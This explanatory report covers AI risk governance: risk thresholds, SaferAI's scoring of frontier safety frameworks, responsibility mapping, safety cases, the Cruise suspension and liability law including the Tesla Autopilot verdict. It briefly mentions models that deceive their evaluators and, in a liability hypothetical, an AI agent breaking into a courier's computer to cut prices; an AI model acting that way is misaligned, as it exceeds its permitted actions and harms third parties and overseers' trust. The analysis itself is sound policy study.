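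The main argument for this approach is that a company can test what a model does but can only guess how many people will try to misuse it and how many will succeed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Some laws use an even simpler proxy, the amount of computing power used in training, to choose which models need closer attention.

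A capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk the company accepts. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, and each person who gets it has a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. If the safeguards stop 99% of them, ten people get help and the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. If the safeguards stop 99.9%, it is about 0.1%. Two companies could have the same capability threshold even if one accepts ten times as much risk as the other, and neither would have to state the risk it accepts.

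Capability thresholds are still useful because engineers can use them to decide when to act without waiting for a reliable forecast. But to show that its safeguards are sufficient, a company also needs a limit on the remaining risk and a reason to think the safeguards keep the risk below that limit. Even a rough range for the remaining risk would let outsiders see what the company was assuming.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

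Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds to what would exist without it:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

Judging a new model by the risk it adds is sensible, because withholding it may protect nobody if anyone can already download a program that does the same thing. But the added risk depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a devastating cyberattack would be 1% without any AI, is 2.9% with the models already available, and would be 3% after a new release. The release adds 0.1 percentage points compared with existing models, but the total is 2 points higher than it would be without AI.

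| Baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2 percentage points |
| Models already available | 0.1 percentage points |

A company that allows an increase of 0.2 percentage points would reject the model under the first baseline and release it under the second. If every company uses the second baseline, the risk can keep rising. Twenty releases that each add 0.1 points would raise it from 1% to 3%, even though each would pass. With a fixed baseline of 1%, the third release would fail.

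*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, found clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that tie required safeguards to what rivals release. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The test in Meta's framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a second model with the same ability would not meet it.

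A company can fairly object to losing customers to a more reckless rival when stopping would make nobody safer. But the people exposed to the risk care about the total risk from all companies. A regulator, unlike any single company, could address both concerns by capping that total and requiring every company to respond when it gets too high.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI researchers scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in an assessment first published in December 2025 and later revised. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have scored much higher without inventing new practices.

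Companies scored especially low on stating an acceptable level of risk. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent. No company combined a severity with a probability. Google DeepMind wrote of its thresholds for misaligned models that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

Nearly every company scored 0% on seeking public input or guidance from outside bodies, such as regulators, about risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to relevant research and to information shared in industry forums, neither of which involves asking the people at risk.

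The safeguards were also vague, as no company set a measurable target for them, such as a limit on how often users may get past a model's refusals. OpenAI did give a number for one capability. A model reaches the threshold for self-improvement if it helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

The scores cover only what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers call their criteria aspirational and say that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the zeros on consultation need little interpretation, because a company that had consulted the public would have good reason to say so.

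Later revisions weakened some commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft, after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. These changes concern what a company does about a risk, and neither company's changes move towards letting outsiders help decide how much risk is acceptable.

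### How workshops changed Berkeley's recommendations

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, consulted outsiders while writing their paper. They held a roundtable on 12 November 2024, published a draft that month, and held an online workshop on 16 December with people from universities, companies, civil society and government.

The draft paper had defined intolerable risk in terms of capabilities that malicious users might exploit. Workshop participants argued that the most likely serious harm would come from the combined effects of AI in important services, such as large-scale discrimination or job losses that deepen inequality. The final paper, published in February 2025, widened its definition to include such harms and added three case studies, on weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation. A new draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose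 models had made a similar shift, so the workshops were probably not the only reason for the changes.

The paper recommends leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty, comparing each model with a suitable baseline, and plotting the likelihood of each outcome against its severity. It also recommends involving many kinds of stakeholders in deliberation about thresholds, and setting "good, not perfect" limits now instead of better ones after a disaster. Setting limits early is sound where the harm could be irreversible, as in a pandemic, because a limit that proves too strict can be relaxed later.

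The wider definition is harder to apply because it includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and people will disagree about which alterations are unwelcome. A company can test whether a model helps with a weapon much more easily than whether it has changed a society for the worse. The workshops show that involving a broader group of experts can change which harms count. Because the participants were specialists, we can't infer from them how much of each harm the public would tolerate.

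### When a catastrophe has a number

Some laws and frameworks contain figures, but most of these figures describe how bad an event must be to count. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 uses different figures from SB 53.

| Source | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
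|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Either kind of harm is enough to meet each definition. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least 100 times SB 53's, so an event could be a catastrophe under Californian law without counting as severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

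None of these definitions is a risk threshold, because none gives a probability. Two developers could use California's definition even if one accepted a one-in-100 yearly chance of killing 51 people and the other accepted only a one-in-a-million chance. Britain's criterion for major industrial sites, by contrast, gives both a number of deaths and a maximum yearly probability.

SB 53 also counts only harm from a single incident. If a model contributed to 500 deaths in separate incidents, none of those incidents would be a catastrophe under the law, however similar their causes. That suits a law about disasters, but it leaves ordinary injuries to other rules.

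Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes published promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break. California could reduce that incentive by specifying what every framework must contain, including the highest probability of catastrophe the company will accept.

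Governments have not agreed on such a figure either. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds before the next summit, in early 2025. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but it still sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

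### Who should choose the limit

Companies know their models best and can change a threshold within days when a new danger appears. They can also try different approaches before anyone knows which works. These are good reasons to let companies design tests and propose safeguards, but weaker reasons to let them choose the acceptable risk, because a looser limit brings them revenue while much of the harm would fall on other people.

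Regulators can apply one limit to every competitor, so a careful company doesn't lose business by complying. They can demand confidential evidence, and they answer to elected governments. But they depend on the industry for much of their information, and a rule that takes three years to write may describe models that are no longer in use. Regulators, like companies, can also hide a political choice inside a technical standard.

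Khlaaf and West argue for setting risk limits through public decisions. They draw on the engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave decisions about them to society. Khlaaf and West argue that elected representatives, regulators and experts set nuclear limits together, and that AI companies have taken over this role by appealing to an arms race with China. Britain's limit for industrial disasters fits their argument because it began as a political decision.

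Survey answers about acceptable risk can differ a hundredfold, and the public has little time to study the evidence. A threat from a foreign military may also need a faster and more secret response than a citizens' panel can give. These difficulties bear more on how to consult people than on whether their tolerance for risk should count. A legislature could ask a well-informed panel how much risk is acceptable, write the answer into law as both a severity and a probability, and leave regulators to decide what evidence a company must produce.

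No test could confirm that a company had kept the risk of a very rare catastrophe below the public limit, so the law would also need requirements that inspectors can check, such as how often safeguards may fail in testing, how well the company must protect its models from theft, and when it must stop a release. Companies would have to explain why meeting those requirements should keep the risk below the limit, and outside experts could challenge the explanation before the company released the model.

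## Assigning duties before deployment and watching limits in use

A limit on harm protects people only if someone has the job of keeping the system within it and the power to stop the system when it goes over. Before switching a system on, organisations need to assign these duties and decide what evidence will lead them to restrict or withdraw it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People who argue about who is "responsible" for an accident may be using the word in different senses. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

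Suppose a hospital record gives a patient's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 50. An AI prescribing tool therefore recommends a dose 60% too large, a doctor approves it, and the overdose injures the patient.

| Responsibility | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whose job was it? | Ward staff had to keep the record accurate, and the doctor had to check the dose |
| Causal | What contributed to the injury? | The wrong weight, the recommendation and the approval |
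| Moral | Who deserves blame? | The doctor, if they could have noticed the error and had a real chance to refuse |
| Legal | Who must pay or face punishment? | Perhaps the hospital, even if its managers did nothing wrong |

On this account, a person deserves blame only if they helped cause the harm, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences and took less care than others could expect. A doctor who couldn't have known that the weight was wrong helped cause the injury but doesn't deserve blame for it. The prescribing tool can cause harm and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can't have moral or legal duties, because it can't choose how to act and the law doesn't treat it as a person.

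Health service guidance in England advises accident investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that causing harm is only one of the conditions for blame, so investigators can trace causes without accusing anyone.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame manufacturers or operators only for behaviour they could predict and control. If a machine learns to do something that neither could have predicted, blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

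Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that no such gap exists because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Lauritz Munch and colleagues argued that a gap could be welcome because it spares people unfair blame and the burden of difficult decisions. In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues disagree with Munch and want to narrow the gap so that organisations learn from accidents and don't expose staff to unfair blame.

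Matthias's argument is strongest for a single surprising output. A company that finds 100 mistakes in 10,000 test prescriptions can't predict which patient will get the next one, but it knows that about one prescription in 100 will be wrong. It can fairly be held responsible for selling the tool with that error rate and for the safeguards it provided. The responsibility gap is then smaller, limited to failures that careful testing would not have found.

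A more common obstacle is the "problem of many hands". Hundreds of people may supply the data, software and approvals behind one recommendation, and after an accident nobody can tell whose decision caused it. Organisations can reduce this problem by recording each person's duties in advance.

### The moral crumple zone

A human operator who has little control over an automated system may still take the blame when it fails, which protects the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Lawyers and safety researchers call someone who bears the legal consequences in this way a "liability sink".

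In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted, but Ryan and colleagues list many other failures from the official investigation. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and lost the record of her path each time, so it couldn't predict the collision properly. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system and did little to check that its drivers were paying attention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable.

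The driver is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road. But people tend to pay less attention to a machine that nearly always works, so a company that relies on someone to watch such a machine for hours should expect lapses and design for them.

### Mapping duties in advance

Ryan and colleagues propose mapping responsibilities while engineers can still change the system. A team lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved, what each has to do, and what each relies on, such as a database or a warning. The team connects these on a diagram and considers how each task could go wrong. A task might be missing, insufficient, incorrect, late, duplicated, or assigned to the wrong person or to someone with too much else to do.

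Porter and colleagues add that a fair duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable and not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty is achievable only if the person has the knowledge, authority and time to carry it out. A team might apply these ideas to the prescribing tool as follows.

| Duty | Holder | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the patient's weight up to date | Nurse | Late: staff weigh patients only on admission | The tool asks for a new weight every three days |
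| Check every dose | Doctor | Overloaded: 120 recommendations a shift | The doctor checks only the 20 most unusual |
| Switch off a faulty tool | Doctor | Wrong person: only the IT department can do it | The hospital gives the ward a switch |
| Look for repeated errors | Nobody | Missing | The supplier and hospital each name someone |

At a minute each, 120 checks would take two hours of the doctor's shift, while 20 would take 20 minutes. Cutting the number to 20 makes the duty achievable but leaves 100 doses without a human check. The hospital can then no longer count the doctor as a safeguard for those doses and needs other evidence that they are safe.

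Ryan and colleagues applied their method to a tool they are developing, which predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications such as a heart attack within six months. The developers could reduce some problems by checking the training data and software. But most of the remedies for wrong or confusing predictions depended on the clinician, who had to study the tool's explanations, talk to the patient and rely on their own expertise. The researchers concluded that a tool meant to help clinicians could increase the risk they carry.

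A hospital that buys its software may not know enough to draw such a map. Coldicutt, in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, reviewed more than 300 sources and found that buyers often lack the information for a meaningful risk assessment. Hospitals could require suppliers to provide this information before signing a contract.

The method has had only expert review, and nobody has yet checked its predictions against a later accident. It can also leave out the people at risk. Ryan and colleagues omitted the pedestrian from their map of the Uber crash because she had no task in the system. A household that depends on a ventilator has no task in running the electricity grid either, so a grid operator using this method should add such households to its map and show who owes them a duty and whom they can call.

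### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries also adopted it after disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire.

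The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. The operator of the invented grid might claim that no ventilator patient faces a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. To support this, it would need evidence about how often emergencies happen, how the controller chooses whom to disconnect, and how long the patients' batteries last. The operator should also record which manager accepted the residual risk, when and why, along with the groups it heard, their objections and what it changed in response. If the batteries last half as long as the operator assumed, anyone can see which claims fail and who has to act.

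Critics say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. They also acknowledge that safety cases can become a paper exercise, as a review found after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. After an accident, a company can also use its safety case as evidence that it took care, so it may be tempted to leave out awkward doubts. A reviewer who can refuse permission to operate, and who talks to people at risk as well as to the company, could reduce that temptation.

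### Arguing that the remaining risk is fair

A system can be safe on average and still put most of its risk on one group. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, propose a broader argument for showing that a system is ethically acceptable to use. They set the demanding test that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

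The team fills in three tables showing how each group benefits, what residual risk it bears, and how the system limits its members' control over their lives. It then looks for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a very small benefit must get compensation or a larger benefit. If the team can't remove these combinations, it shouldn't deploy the system. The team also checks that the system won't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people, or representatives they trust, discuss the distribution and adjust it until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise.

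The hypothetical grid emergency in the first section, where the controller briefly cuts power to 40 patients on ventilators to reduce the risk of a regional blackout, shows how this could work.

| Ventilator patients | Chance of injury if the controller does nothing | Chance of injury if it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 it disconnects | 20 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
| The other 760 | 20 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

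Even the 40 patients are safer with the controller, but their risk is 11 times that of the other patients. If backup batteries would remove most of the difference at a modest cost and the operator refused to pay for them, the 40 could reasonably reject the arrangement.

The method's results depend heavily on who decides which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues suggest having an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep powerful groups from dominating the discussion, but that person would have considerable power. The method also lacks agreed ways to measure harms such as lost privacy, and Porter and colleagues illustrated it only with an imaginary taxi service.

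Habli and colleagues place this ethics argument at the top of their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. The arguments below it cover first the whole system, including its operators and backups, and then the AI models inside it. Engineers should be able to trace each technical test back to a harm that someone wants to prevent.

One of their examples is an AI tool that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can injure a patient. In 2,160 past cases, doctors had made sudden changes in 3%, but the tool recommended them in 35%. The engineers gave the model information about changes in dose and added a penalty to its training:

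penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A change of 0.70 adds no penalty, while a change of 1.25 adds a penalty of 0.5λ. After retraining, the tool recommended sudden changes in 170 of the same cases (8%), down from 756.

This is good evidence that the engineers reduced the hazard, but it doesn't show that patients would do better, because the test used old records. Someone still has to accept the risk in the remaining 170 cases or add another safeguard. The software shouldn't block every sudden dose change, since doctors sometimes make them too, but it could hold each one until a doctor confirms it.

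### Enforcing rules while the system runs

A program that holds a dose for confirmation is a runtime check, which compares what a system is about to do with a set of rules and intervenes if necessary. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built one for a care robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules in a version of the "when, then, unless" form described earlier. For example, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot must explain why they can't eat yet, unless their glucose is low. In that case, it must give them an approved snack and tell a nurse. Another rule forbids sharing a patient's data without consent.

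The checking program is separate from the software that plans the robot's work. It monitors the situation, works out what the rules require and overrides the robot's other plans. In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, it selected the correct action every time. It added an average delay of 76 milliseconds and never more than 104. That is fast enough for a robot serving snacks, but a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about a metre in 76 milliseconds.

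The researchers fed the conditions directly into the program, so the test shows that the program responds correctly when a patient's glucose is entered as low, but not that the robot would detect low glucose. A demonstration on a real humanoid robot didn't yet include time limits, so that robot could not have enforced a four-minute limit on calling for help. The rules may also be incomplete. Four academics reviewed them, but the paper reports no review by patients or nurses.

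Staff can change the rules while the robot is running, without rewriting the rest of its software. That would help after an incident, but someone could just as easily relax a rule that residents had approved. The map of duties should therefore name who may change a rule and whom they must tell.

### Deciding in advance when to act

A runtime check deals with one action at a time. To notice that a system is becoming more dangerous, people have to collect incident reports and compare them with a trigger, a result they have agreed will lead to a particular response. In Porter and colleagues' example of an imaginary taxi service, residents might consent on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold.

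Choosing a trigger involves the same trade-off as choosing an alert threshold. Suppose a panel accepts a grid controller that is expected to cause an average of two injuries a year. If injuries happen independently, the yearly number will vary by chance as follows.

| Trigger | Chance of reaching it if the average is still two | Chance if the average has doubled to four |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more injuries | 32% | 76% |
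| Five or more injuries | 5% | 37% |

A trigger of five injuries would miss a doubling of the risk in most years, while a trigger of three would often go off when the risk hadn't changed. The operator could use both, so that three injuries would lead to a published investigation, and after five it would have to switch back to the older equipment and recall the panel. Near misses are more common than injuries, so counting them as well would reveal a problem sooner. But staff have to report them, which they are more likely to do if they don't expect unfair blame.

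### How California suspended Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, according to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023). The taxi also hit her, then tried to pull over to make the situation safer and dragged her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

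*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the robotaxi's software had lost track of the pedestrian and failed to detect her, although her legs were partly visible to one of the car's cameras. Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring the car to wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after it hit a pedestrian. The rule to pull over after a collision is sensible in most cases, but it needed an exception for a person under the car.

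People also failed to pass on information. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that contractors on the remote assistance team seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer information about the dragging. An investigation commissioned by the company blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things.

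The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the department can do this when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and that a suspension has no set length. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise's failure to disclose the full details was one of the reasons.

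A broad power like this is useful because it lets a regulator act on one alarming crash before there is enough data to prove that a fleet is dangerous. But 22 days passed between the crash and the suspension, and the department depended partly on Cruise for information that the company had reason to withhold. A duty to send regulators the complete video within hours of any serious injury would have given Cruise less discretion. Regulators could also publish examples of "unreasonable" risks so that companies and residents know what to expect.

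*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) says the city had already asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over these vehicles, to impose safety requirements before letting them expand. A suspension is a good time to revisit those requirements with the city, ambulance crews and pedestrians, because the company needs permission to return.

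Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*. A safety driver can stop the car, but the driver in Tempe was also supposed to do that. Before a company relies on a safety driver again, it should show the regulator how quickly the car warns the driver, how long a shift lasts, and who checks that the driver is still watching the road.

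## Blame and liability after harm

A driverless taxi that stays within an agreed risk limit will still injure someone eventually. Courts, insurers and prosecutors then have to decide who pays for the victim's losses and whether anyone deserves punishment. Companies anticipate this, so liability law also affects how much risk they take.

### One crash under four sets of rules

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane at night and hits a cyclist. Her care and lost earnings come to £500,000. A recent software update had made the taxi worse at recognising cyclists in the dark, and the developer's tests missed the problem. The cyclist had also forgotten to turn on her lights. If a court holds her 20% responsible, that leaves £400,000 for someone else to pay.

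Under negligence law, an injured person must prove that someone owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and so caused the injury. To prove this against a developer, they would need the developer's test records and an expert to explain what a careful developer would have tested. If the developer tested as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect, the injured person gets no compensation.

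Under product liability, the cyclist must prove that the taxi was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The definition of a defect varies, but under the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, a claimant would usually have to show that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. The cyclist could offer the previous version of the software as that alternative. Someone hurt by a mistake that every version makes would have a much harder case.

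Under strict liability in its purest form, the victim has to prove only that the taxi caused her injury. Courts have traditionally reserved it for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Lawyers often call product liability "strict" too, because it doesn't depend on fault, but the victim still has to prove a defect.

In an insurer-pays-first scheme, a woman harmed in a crash with a self-driving taxi claims from the taxi's insurer. She must show that the taxi caused the crash while driving itself. If she does, the insurer pays her compensation, say £400,000, and can then try to recover the money from the developer.

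| Rules | What the cyclist must prove | Who pays her | If no known test could have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the injury | Whoever was careless | She bears the loss |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | The manufacturer | It depends on the country |
| Strict liability | The taxi caused the injury | Whoever the law names, such as the developer | The same party still pays |
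| Insurer pays first | The taxi was driving itself and caused the crash | The insurer | The insurer pays, and may not recover the money |

### Britain's insurer-first scheme

Britain already has the insurer-first rule in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was careless. It can also reclaim money from a policyholder who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

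The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the other responsibilities. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives throughout its life. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. If someone is in the driving seat, that person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives enough warning, and remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. Companies commit an offence if they give the government false safety information or withhold information it needs. The government has been aiming to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

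The scheme suits the cyclist because she doesn't have to find the fault in the software. The insurer faces a company with engineers and lawyers, but it can afford its own. Its claim against the developer still depends on ordinary negligence and product law, and Britain's main product liability statute, from 1987, leaves it unclear whether software on its own counts as a product. If insurers can't recover the money, taxi owners will pay for developers' mistakes through their premiums, and developers will have less reason to prevent those mistakes.

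### The EU's new product liability law

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault and explicitly covers software and AI. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it also covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount.

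Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many seem likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's briefing, counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished too, and its new law applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Others may have finished in the autumn. Until a country adopts the directive, victims there generally can't rely on it against a private company.

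The new rules also help victims with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records in a form people can understand. If the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted this last rule in less demanding terms than the directive, which could lead to a dispute about whether the directive allows this.

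Some differences between countries are deliberate. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland excludes this "development risk" defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. If no known test could have revealed the taxi's fault, the cyclist could win in Helsinki but lose in Berlin. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so cars covered by the old and new laws will share the roads for years.

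The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. In some circumstances, it would have let courts presume that a company's carelessness had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Its withdrawal leaves a gap for people who suffer harm from AI other than injury or property damage. Someone who loses welfare benefits because a caseworker trusted a bad AI recommendation can't normally use the product rules, and has to prove who was at fault under national law.

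### Proposals in the United States

Americans harmed by AI mostly depend on state law. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks but creates no new liability for harm, according to the California State Senate. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* describes a separate California bill, AB 316, since signed into law, which stops developers from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is a practical answer to the "responsibility gap", although the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

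The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to find cheaper deliveries, and the agent breaks into a courier's computer to change the prices. The courier could claim against the developer, even though it never agreed to the developer's terms and may have no contract with anyone involved. Courts would still have to decide what counts as unintended, for example whether the break-in would qualify if the shop had told the agent to get the price down by any means. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has one Republican backer.

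It competes with other proposals. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has written model bills for the states. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophes that the most capable models cause, and treats developing those models as an ultra-hazardous activity. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the bill would also stop developers from forcing victims into private arbitration or shifting liability to others by contract.

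### Two fatal crashes

American courts have already dealt with people who relied too much on automated driving. After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury considered how much the company was at fault.

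A jury did consider that in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on a country road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

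The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out facts that help each side. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour for that road. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. The victims' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot.

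But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, yet it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on elsewhere. Its software could have enforced this safety rule, at least in part, but Tesla left that to the driver.

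In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Hoodline (2026) gives the total compensatory damages, the money for the victims' losses, as $129 million. Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million.

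The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in a brief that the punitive award exceeds Florida's legal cap and the limits in the US Constitution (WLF, 2026).

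Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The punitive award against Tesla is well above three times the company's own share of those damages (about $128 million) but well below three times the victims' full losses ($387 million). The award may therefore depend partly on which figure the appeal court accepts. Tesla has settled another case, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Settlements pay victims sooner but give other courts little guidance.

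Under the EU's directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim just because someone else, such as the driver, also contributed to the harm. On the same findings, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million, less anything the driver had already paid, but probably no punitive damages. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI models, called joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. This protects victims when another responsible party is bankrupt or can't be found, but it may also make a company pay for mistakes that were mostly someone else's.

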